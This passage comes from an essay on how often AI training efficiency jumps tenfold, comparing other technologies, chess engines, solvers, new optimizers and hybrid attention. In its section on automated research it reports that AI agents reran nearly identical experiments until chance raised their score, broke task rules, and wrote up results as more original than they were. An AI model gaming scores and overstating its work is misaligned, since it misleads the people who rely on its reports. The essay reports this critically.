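The arithmetic supports Alexander on computers. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, can perform all the operations used to train GPT-3 in about two hours. Large computers may also help labs notice good methods. Forethought points out that if nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, because its advantage grows with compute. A "small" experiment at a leading lab can now use hundreds of H100s, as Josephson notes, which is enough to reveal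 some benefits that the small models of 2019 could not.

But chips caused only part of the delay. Some failures appear only late in very long runs. According to Hernanz, when the developers of Laguna M.1 combined Muon with mixture-of-experts, the experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, and training eventually broke down. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so a test as long as its entire training would have missed the problem. The experts also collapsed in early runs of another model, Trinity Large. Its developers made six changes at once and never tested which had helped.

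Later adopters often repeat earlier tests. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a set of Portuguese language models, tested Muon on 25 billion tokens before adopting it, although Moonshot had already used it to train a trillion-parameter model.

Existing software also makes existing methods easier to use than new ones. Moonshot had to write new code before it could use Muon in large runs, and a replacement for the transformer would probably need far more. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined the designs that developers added to a widely used library of language models up to mid-November 2026. Of 43 new designs, 38 took at least two of their three main building blocks from another model.

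This matters less if labs can adopt a new design gradually. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 59 releases from 14 model families and found that attention designs were becoming more varied. More models now mix ordinary attention with other kinds of layers, so a lab can replace part of a transformer and keep most of its software.

Labs' reluctance to risk a new paradigm could also delay adoption, and Alexander himself expects such reluctance while language models keep improving. But delaying a very large gain would be expensive. A lab planning a $500 million training run might be able to test a new method at 1 percent of that cost, or $5 million. A 1.05-fold gain would save about $24 million, roughly the cost of five such tests, while a tenfold gain would save $450 million. Caution should therefore delay small improvements more than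 breakthroughs, unless the breakthrough shows no benefit in the cheaper test.

Alexander is probably right that a five-year wait is unlikely to recur. But the quickest recent cases, Muon and reasoning training, both fitted into existing models, and there has been no wholly new network design to show how quickly today's labs would adopt one. For such a design, a lag between Muon's seven months and GPT-3's three years seems a reasonable guess.

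### How much warning forecasters get

Slow adoption makes the average easier to forecast. In the example above, once a quarter of new models use the tenfold method, three quarters of its gain, measured on a log scale, is still to come. The average will rise another 5.6-fold as the rest switch, even if nobody invents anything else. A forecaster who tracks published methods and the share of models using them can predict much of this rise.

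The best single model is harder to predict than the field's average, because a lab can use its own invention before anyone else hears of it. DeepSeek published latent attention together with the first model that used it, so the public had no warning. Barnett counts 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 as the company's own, and DeepSeek is more open than most labs. Closed labs often don't disclose even which optimizer they use. If one of them found a tenfold gain, the first public sign might be a finished model. The slow adoption that smooths the field's average would begin only after the frontier had jumped.

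## How often other technologies and algorithms have jumped

Language models have a short history, and companies have kept much of it private. Other technologies have records that go back decades or centuries, so several researchers have used those records to estimate how often progress jumps. Their estimates depend heavily on how they chose the technologies and what they measured.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

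The largest collection is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020. It covers 38 trends, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings, the height of the tallest building and the power of explosives. AI Impacts extended each past trend and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. Suppose a measure has been growing by 2 units a year, then rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

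AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Many of them appeared in sparse or erratic data, so the team also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced clear breaks worth more than a century of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor.

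Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. If power had kept doubling every 500 years, that rise would have taken

$$500 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{4500}{2}\right) \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons put explosive power about 7,000 years ahead of its previous trend, or 3 million years ahead if the trend is assumed to rise by a constant amount each year. The jump is huge either way, but in less extreme cases the choice of curve can determine whether something counts as a jump. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that better fits the size of British warships.

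Whether a technology jumped also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but there may not have been a jump in power per dollar, because they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Training compute is closer to a monetary cost than to a physical measure like power per kilogram.

Penicillin caused no jump in the treatment of syphilis, one of its main early uses. AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis cases or deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Treatment was already improving very quickly when penicillin arrived. Not long before, mercury was still a usual treatment, and doctors had begun to infect patients with malaria on purpose. The drug that penicillin replaced seems to have worked nearly as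 well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant.

### What the frequency means

About 32 percent of the trends had at least one clear jump of a century or more. This is a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar technologies, because AI Impacts wanted examples to study, so it searched for cases that looked likely to contain jumps and asked other people to suggest some. Each trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year on average, but this includes long stretches of ancient history with poor data.

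AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so neither figure gives the chance of a tenfold gain in AI. In a field that improves by 1 percent a year, a tenfold gain equals 231 years of progress. If training efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold gain equals little more than two years and would be too small for the list. A ten-year jump would require a gain of about 30,000-fold.

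Large, clear jumps supplied less than half of the progress, even in a collection of trends chosen for its jumps. Averaged across the trends, they supplied 16 percent of progress on a log scale. In the trends that had at least one, they supplied 38 percent of total progress.

Jumps were also much more common in trends for product features, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 discontinuities of any quality, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it resembles Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models brought a modest initial jump and a steeper trend.

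Some jumps happened when a technology that had been improving gradually became able to do a new task. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. By 1919 aircraft could cross the Atlantic and were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record for the crossing jumped even though aircraft had improved gradually. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could similarly have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles. The same could happen with an AI method if researchers improved it in small training runs while missing software kept it out of large ones.

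### Sempere's count

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a more representative sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 had a large one. Sempere guessed that a third of these would hold up under a more thorough investigation, which leaves 4 in 50, and used that rate as the starting point for a forecast about AI.

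A researcher from the AI Impacts project compared the two lists, which shared eight technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible large jumps. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, so Sempere's guess of a third was reasonable. But the researcher objected that some entries, such as robotics, are broad fields with many separate technologies, and so have many chances to include a jump. Sempere replied that large jumps appeared in 24 percent of the broad entries and the same share of the narrow ones.

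Another critic doubted that the distinction is useful, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, a historian can make even the Industrial Revolution look continuous. The critic thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. This is a fair point about the effects of AI, but someone forecasting training costs still needs to know how far they can fall at once.

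A more basic weakness is that Sempere's sample probably overrepresents sudden advances. Wikipedia's editors are likely to list technologies that made a large difference, and sudden advances are more memorable than gradual ones. Sempere also relied on quick personal judgements, and acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many. The 24 percent is useful mainly as evidence that large jumps are not extremely rare among well-known technologies.

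### Algorithms in textbooks and in use

Other algorithms are a closer comparison to AI than bridges or bombs. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and over 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem, such as sorting a list. After the first algorithm, the average family had only 1.44 improvements. Nearly half the families hardly improved, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Sherry and Thompson say improvements were typically large but infrequent.

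The size of these improvements depends on the size of the problem. Suppose one method needs $n^2$ steps to process $n$ items and a better one needs $n \log_2 n$. The gain is

$$\frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}$$

or about 100-fold for a thousand items and 50,000-fold for a million. These are scale-dependent improvements of an extreme kind. For the median family, progress averaged 6 percent a year on problems with a thousand items and 28 percent on problems with a billion.

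Part of this lumpiness comes from how Sherry and Thompson counted. They included an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows with $n$, which leaves out any change that makes a program 5 percent faster at every size. This rule would exclude nearly all the speedrun's small records. They also studied algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which neural network training doesn't do.

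Software running on real problems has improved more smoothly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found mostly incremental improvements, which formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years, in satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much to these gains as better hardware did.

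Steady average progress can hide very large gains on some problems and none on others. Programs for satisfiability problems improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions. Yet one problem in a separate collection took 311 seconds with a leading program from 1994 and 0.02 seconds with one from 1996, about 15,000 times faster. None of the programs tested up to 2008 could solve another problem in the collection. The researcher who assembled the collection chose it to illustrate fast progress, so the 15,000-fold speedup is not typical.

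In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured algorithmic progress in image recognition by the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network whose contest victory helped start the deep-learning boom. By 2019 that requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Two tenfold gains would have reduced it 100-fold, so at most one could have occurred. But the calculation starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any gain from AlexNet itself. It also keeps AlexNet's accuracy as the target, so it could miss methods that help only at higher accuracy.

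AlexNet may not have been a jump either. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on only two years of contest results.

### Chess engines

Small improvements to chess programs are among the best documented. Volunteers propose changes to Stockfish, a free program, and a testing system called Fishtest plays the old and new versions against each other. Stockfish's developers say the system can use tens of thousands of processor cores. A test of 60,000 games has a standard error of at most about 1.4 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so testers can detect changes of only a few points.

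Most of Stockfish's progress came from thousands of such changes, but one gain was much larger. Programmers had long written rules for judging positions, based on human experts' concepts. In 2020 they replaced many of these rules with a small neural network trained on millions of positions. The idea came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network alone added more than 80 Elo points. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that version 12, the first release to use the network, was about 130 points stronger than version 11. That figure includes the tuning that went with the network and other changes since version 11.

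Stockfish's developers estimate that the program gained at least 400 Elo points between 2016 and 2021. Neural evaluation therefore accounted for about 20 percent of the total if it added 80 points, and at most 33 percent if it added all 130. Elo points are roughly proportional to log-gain because each doubling of computer speed adds a similar number of points. Grace reports an old rule of thumb from chess forums of 60 points per doubling, which makes 80 to 130 points equal to a 2.5- to 4.5-fold gain in speed. Each doubling adds fewer points at higher levels of play, so the true gain may be larger.

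Progress since then has been steady. For each version from 16 to 19, the maximum gain over the previous version was between 44 and 50 points. Stockfish's developers also say that version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 with about the same quality.

These figures count the compute used to play, not to train the network. The training data for Stockfish 18 included over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, another chess program that uses a neural network. Part of the improvement therefore came from more computation done before play, as with distillation in language models.

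Older chess records are harder to interpret. Grace found that nearly all progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when the program Rybka 3 took the lead. The jump on one well-known rating list came partly from faster computers introduced at about the same time, but two other lists also showed a large jump without a hardware change.

### Integer-programming solvers

The other detailed record comes from integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Robert Bixby (2012) reports testing twelve versions of CPLEX, a commercial, general-purpose solver for these problems, on 1,892 real problems. The versions were released between 1991 and 2007, but he ran them all on identical machines, which removes almost all of the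 effect of hardware.

The gains from one version to the next multiply to more than 29,000-fold. The largest gain, in 1998, was just over tenfold, or about 22 percent of the total gain on a log scale. A gain of nearly 5.5-fold in 1994 accounted for another 17 percent, and the first gain, of about 3.1-fold, accounted for 11 percent. The other eight averaged about 1.9-fold.

The tenfold step came from methods that were already public. Mathematicians had published useful ones for some thirty years, but commercial solvers had adopted almost none of them. In 1998 the developers of CPLEX set out to add as many as possible at once. Bixby thinks leading researchers would have said beforehand that the resulting performance was impossible. Public methods can therefore still produce a surprise, because experts may not know how much the methods will achieve together.

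Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, continues the record with Gurobi, a newer solver that started out about as fast as CPLEX 11. Six new versions brought gains of between 1.3- and 2.5-fold, for a total of 43.2-fold. The share of the largest step is similar in all three records:

| Software | Total gain | Largest step | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
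| Stockfish, 2016–2021 | at least 400 Elo | 80–130 Elo | about 20–33% |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11 | 29,530× | 10× | 22% |
| Gurobi 1.0 to 7.0 | 43.2× | 2.5× | 24% |

(The solver shares are on a log scale. If the two solvers count as one continuous record, the tenfold step supplies about 16 percent.)

Bixby co-founded the companies behind both solvers, but independent work also finds large gains. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) found that algorithms for integer programming became about 50 times faster, while hardware became 20 times faster. The algorithmic gain is only about 1.2-fold a year, compared with Bixby's 1.8-fold a year since 1991. The later study starts after the 1998 step, and it couldn't measure the improvement on 149 test problems that no old solver had finished in 24 hours.

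Recent speed-ups are smaller. Gurobi reports an average speed-up of 13.1 percent for version 12. Its *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* gives 8.2 percent for version 13, and its *What's New* gives 26 percent for version 14. These figures come from the company's own tests, which weight easy and hard problems differently from Bixby's. Still, they fit Byrnes's view that improvements to an established method eventually become harder to find, though here the slowdown took more than twenty years to appear.

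### How far these cases resemble AI training

The largest steps in chess and integer programming accounted for about the same share of total progress as the transformer does in the estimate by Ho and colleagues (23 percent), and a far smaller share than it does in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues (72 percent). But neither Stockfish nor the integer-programming solvers replaced their central method during these periods. Stockfish kept its search procedure when it adopted a neural network, and the solvers still divide a problem into branches and rule out the bad ones, as they did in the 1960s. These records are therefore a better guide to progress between changes of method, such as in the years since the transformer, than to how often such changes happen.

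Measurement is also much noisier in AI. Bixby could run every old version on the same machines, and Stockfish's testers can play thousands of games overnight. No lab can retrain its largest model dozens of times to check a 1 percent improvement, or test every old recipe at today's scale. Labs must rely on small models, whose results may not carry over. They probably miss many small gains that Stockfish's testers would catch, so large gains would make up a greater share of measured progress.

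The growth of compute makes the comparison harder still, because some training methods gain more at larger scales. Faster computers may also help researchers find better algorithms. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that many good ideas take too much computation to explore until hardware improves. If so, progress should continue on algorithms that can use many processors at once and slow on those that must run one step at a time, because recent hardware gains have come mainly from adding processors.

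Linear programming, the simpler problem inside integer programming, gives this idea a little support. Bixby wrote in 2012 that its standard algorithms had barely improved since 2004, and that methods that could use many processors were increasingly beating the older ones that could not. Compute for the largest AI models has grown much faster than ordinary computer speed, so AI researchers may have been able to test new ideas unusually quickly. If that growth slowed, forecasts based on the past rate of improvement could be too high, even if plenty of good ideas remained.

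## Whether a successor to today's methods is in sight

Forecasters can get some idea of whether the next large change of method is already in development by looking at the methods researchers now propose as replacements for parts of the standard recipe. They can't learn this from historical records. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best of these methods cut training compute by about a factor of two, and most saved much less. Leading developers have mostly added them to the transformer instead of replacing it.

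### New optimizers

Muon is one of several newer optimizers that adjust a whole matrix of parameters at once, whereas AdamW, long the standard choice, adjusts each parameter separately. Papers on new optimizers often report training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, checked such claims by comparing ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that many earlier papers had used a poorly tuned AdamW, with settings taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times.

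How optimizers rank also depends on when in training they are compared and how much text the models are trained on. An optimizer that leads halfway through can fall behind late in training, as the learning rate falls. Muon did best with the usual amount of text for a model's size, but two other matrix-based optimizers did better with eight times as much.

Other tests differ on how large Muon's gain is and whether it shrinks as compute grows. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.11 to 1.18. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) reports a gain of 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for a modified version. Its scaling curves were almost parallel, which suggests that the gain stays constant as compute grows. On a log scale, a gain of 1.1 is 4 percent of a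 tenfold breakthrough, and a gain of 1.55 is 19 percent.

Fewer training steps don't always save time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested Muon on image-generating networks with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon reduced the loss more per step at every size, but each step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate levels of loss sooner.

Moonshot has done the largest documented training runs with Muon. Its Kimi K2 model had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This shows that Muon works at that scale. To measure how much Muon saves, a lab would have to train the whole model again with AdamW. *Dion3* (2026) also argues that Moonshot's success depended on having a model with mostly small matrices and training software that stored parameters in a way that suited Muon. Newer versions of that software no longer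 do this.

### Linear attention and hybrids

A more ambitious proposal is to replace attention, the transformer's central component. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention and state-space models, such as Mamba, instead keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and update it after each token, so their computation grows only in proportion to length.

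Gated DeltaNet, a widely used version, stores its summary in a matrix $S$. For each token $t$, the layer produces a value $v_t$ to store, a key $k_t$ that acts as its label, and a query $q_t$ for looking things up. One variant updates and reads the summary as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes old information fade. The part in brackets changes the value the summary already holds under the same key before the new value goes in, and erases the old value completely when $\beta_t$ is 0.5.

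Linear attention layers use far less memory than ordinary ones. For a text of 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer can need 485 times as much. But linear layers compress the text into a summary of fixed size, which can't hold every detail, so models built only from them struggle to copy or recall exact passages. Hybrid models keep some ordinary attention layers to help with this, often one for every three linear ones.

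*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large and close comparison between a hybrid and an existing transformer, Olmo 3. The hybrid has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same recipe as Olmo 3, using roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer, which are gains in token efficiency of about 1.5× and 2.0×. The hybrid was worse than Olmo 3 at programming after the main training run, but better in every main category after the next stage.

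Merrill and colleagues also fitted the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to smaller models. With the exponents fixed at 0.22, the clearest difference was in the coefficient $B$, which measures how much loss comes from limited data. It was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If everything else were equal, the transformer would need more tokens by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

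This factor would be the same for models of every size. But Merrill and colleagues project that the saving will grow with size, from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. That growth depends on differences in the other fitted numbers that could be due to chance. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is much stronger evidence than this projection.

One theory of why hybrids learn more efficiently treats language as a very large number of separate small tasks, some common and some rare. A network that can represent a task exactly needs fewer examples and parameters to learn it than one that has to memorise many cases. Hybrids can represent some tasks that neither kind of layer can represent alone, including some involved in following computer code. The theory predicts that hybrids have a lower loss curve with the same exponent. If that is right, their advantage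 over transformers won't keep growing with compute the way the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did.

Other comparisons also favour hybrids. For *Kimi Linear* (2025), Zhang, Tao and colleagues trained a hybrid and a full-attention model, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the full-attention model scored 47.2. In smaller scaling experiments, they carefully tuned the settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrids, which if anything favoured full attention. The hybrid also processes inputs of a million tokens 2.9 times as fast, but has little speed advantage at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that hybrids consistently beat pure attention, and that even seven linear layers for each attention layer worked well at large compute budgets.

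Several leading open models now use hybrids:

| Model | Total parameters | Linear layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | three quarters |
| Largest Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 45 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 of 93 |

The Qwen figures come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and the Kimi K3 layer count comes from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

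Kimi K3 shows roughly how much many such changes add up to. Moonshot says on its product site that K3's training is about 2.5 times as efficient as that of K2, which came out a year earlier (Kimi, 2026). The gain comes from linear attention, new connections between layers, a mixture-of-experts design that uses a smaller share of its experts, and better training and data recipes, which include a modified Muon. If five changes had contributed equally, each would have improved efficiency only 1.2-fold, though Moonshot hasn't broken the gain down this way. The total doesn't require a breakthrough, and it is close to the 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the decade to 2023.

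### Diffusion models and learning after deployment

Diffusion language models start with masked text and fill in many tokens at once over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. Their main attraction is speed, so they could be valuable even if they don't save any training compute. Ant Group's LLaDA2.0, from 2025, has 100 billion parameters, but Ant made it by converting an ordinary language model, so its size is little evidence of how much compute it takes to train a diffusion model from scratch. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 still write one token at a time.

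Another group of proposals would let models keep learning after release. Today's models can use notes or earlier messages, but their parameters normally stay fixed. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes a design with a long-term memory that changes during use. Its developers had tested it with only about 1.3 billion parameters, and how to choose what the model should remember was still unsolved. Safe Superintelligence's planned product, which is supposed to adapt to each user, may also belong to this group.

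Like world models, learning after deployment could matter a great deal without appearing as a compute-equivalent gain. A model that learned a company's procedures over several months might become much more useful to that company while its score on a standard exam stayed the same.

### The Frankle and Rush wager

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether the transformer will keep its lead. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position" in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins if not.

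The bet is still open in early December 2026, but Frankle is very likely to win unless the judges read "Transformer-like" narrowly. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the chance that transformers still lead at 98 percent. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* put it at 64 percent. These are earlier figures, possibly from different dates, so the gap may not reflect a current disagreement.

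Whether hybrid models count as transformers depends on the wording. About three quarters of Kimi K3's layers use linear attention. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, also changed the other 24 layers, so that each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions in them, according to Raschka. Both models keep the transformer's overall structure and some form of attention, so I think "Transformer-like" fits them. The companies with the most capable models don't publish their designs, so a narrow reading of the term could be hard to apply to those models.

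A win for Frankle would be only weak evidence that progress has been gradual. Developers could replace most of a transformer one part at a time and save a lot of compute, yet still have a model that everyone calls transformer-like.

### Why it is hard to spot a method that wins at scale

When labs test new methods on small models, they can accept a method whose advantage fades in larger models, as Wen and colleagues found with optimizers, or reject one that would have become valuable with more compute.

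The transformer was fairly easy to spot. Forethought reports that in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its gain over the LSTM was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. A harder case is a method that starts out worse. Suppose it is half as efficient as the old method at 10¹⁸ FLOP but would be ten times as efficient at 10²⁶. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies its gain by the same factor $g$, then

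$$0.5 \times g^8 = 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = 20^{1/8} \approx 1.45$$

The new method would overtake the old one at about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed could reach in about six hours. A lab that stopped testing at 10¹⁸ FLOP would see a gain of 0.5 and reject the method. A lab that also tested it at 10¹⁹ would see the gain rise to 0.73 and might predict that it would keep rising. A future tenfold gain should therefore be detectable with little compute if it grows this regularly.

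But poor tuning can easily hide the trend. The gain in this example changes by a factor of 1.45 between the two tests, while Wen and colleagues changed AdamW's speed by a factor of two by adjusting a single setting. A lab would have to tune both methods well at both sizes before it could trust the slope.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) shows how misleading an untuned comparison can be. It tested a version of Muon that changes weight decay during training. Without separate tuning for each method, the new version's advantage looked about ten times too large and shrank as the models grew. With tuning, the advantage was small but grew with model size. Someone who saw only the untuned results might have concluded that the method would be useless at scale. The upward trend is still uncertain, because it rests on three sizes of very small model.

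Some methods don't improve regularly with scale. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so the model learns little if it never produces one. A model that tries each problem 16 times, with a 0.1 percent chance of success on each attempt, will solve a problem at least once only 1.6 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance, it will do so 81 percent of the time. Forethought thinks this is one reason why training models to reason works very poorly below a certain scale. A lab that tried it only on small models could have dismissed it, because it would have seen little sign in the slope of its results that the method would work on larger ones.

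Testing a new component alone can also be misleading. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared several kinds of linear layer in models with 340 million parameters. Gated DeltaNet had the highest accuracy without full attention, but HGRN2 did best when combined with it.

Most small-scale gains fade at larger scales and each large test is expensive, so labs can't test every idea at full scale. Their best option is probably to run well-tuned tests at several sizes, then scale up the few methods whose results improve fastest with size. This should catch methods that improve steadily, but it could miss those that only work above a certain size.

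### Whether automated research finds small or large gains

AI agents can now run these experiments themselves, which could let labs test many more ideas. Results so far suggest that agents are much better at combining and tuning known methods than at inventing new ones.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report an Epoch AI test in which they asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a model after its main training run. The target was the improvement from SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

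Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but its method slowed training. After adjusting for time and leaving out improvements that broke the rules of the task, Epoch AI credited Sol with 15 percent. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were.

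Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the agents struggled both to come up with ideas and to make a known one work.

Agents have had a similar problem with less clearly defined research. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which discusses the study, calls this weakness an unresolved bottleneck.

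AI agents get much better results from tuning. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access and started with a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The best human entry took 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap.

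The whole gap between the starting recipe and the human entry was small, although Fable 5's result looks far more impressive than its failure on Epoch AI's test. The starting recipe took 1.27 times as many steps as the human entry and 1.21 times as many as Fable 5's. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The best agents kept weak results for further testing, retried old ideas after changing the recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped. One of Fable 5's late improvements saved 31 steps, or about 1 percent.

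Anthropic, describing its own use of AI, similarly says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Automated research may therefore speed up small improvements first, which could raise the overall rate of progress considerably without any breakthrough.

These tests are weak evidence about what agents will be able to find even next year. Epoch AI used one human invention as its target, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Agents may also find small gains partly because their tasks reward small gains. A speedrun gives quick feedback on a small model, so an agent has no reason to pursue a method that starts out worse and wins only with more compute. Labs could instead reward methods whose advantage grows across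 several model sizes, although each attempt would then take more compute.

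## Estimating the chance of another tenfold gain

Forecasters can estimate the chance of another tenfold gain from how often they have arrived in the past, even though no method now in testing looks likely to produce one. There have been perhaps one to three such gains since modern deep learning took off in 2012. With so few events, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions that would matter little if the record were longer.

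### Alexander's estimate from Lindy's law

The simplest estimate comes from Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. If $T$ years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than another $s$ years is

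$$P(\text{wait} > s) = \frac{T}{T+s}$$

The chance of an advance within three years is therefore 1 − 9/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, and the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. He concludes that people who think human-level AI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously that it might arrive soon.

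The formula holds if breakthroughs arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and if every rate from zero up to some maximum $K$ seemed equally likely at the start. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives it by averaging over the possible rates. At a known rate $\lambda$, the chance of waiting more than $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}$$

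Dividing the value at $T+s$ by the value at $T$ gives Alexander's formula. The expected wait gets longer because each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate is low, even though the rate never changes. This argument only works if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster is sure that the rate exceeds some minimum, the effect eventually fades.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that people often know something about how long such things usually last. The rule is reasonable only without that knowledge. Applied to a woman on her 50th birthday, it gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

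That is closer to the truth for AI breakthroughs than for human lives, but the rule still gives strange answers soon after an event. In mid-2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 75 percent chance of an equal advance within three years, and none came. Ord shows that if someone applied the rule every year until the next breakthrough, about half the predicted waits would be too short and half too long, whatever the true pattern of breakthroughs, though all of them could still be very inaccurate.

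### Counting past breakthroughs

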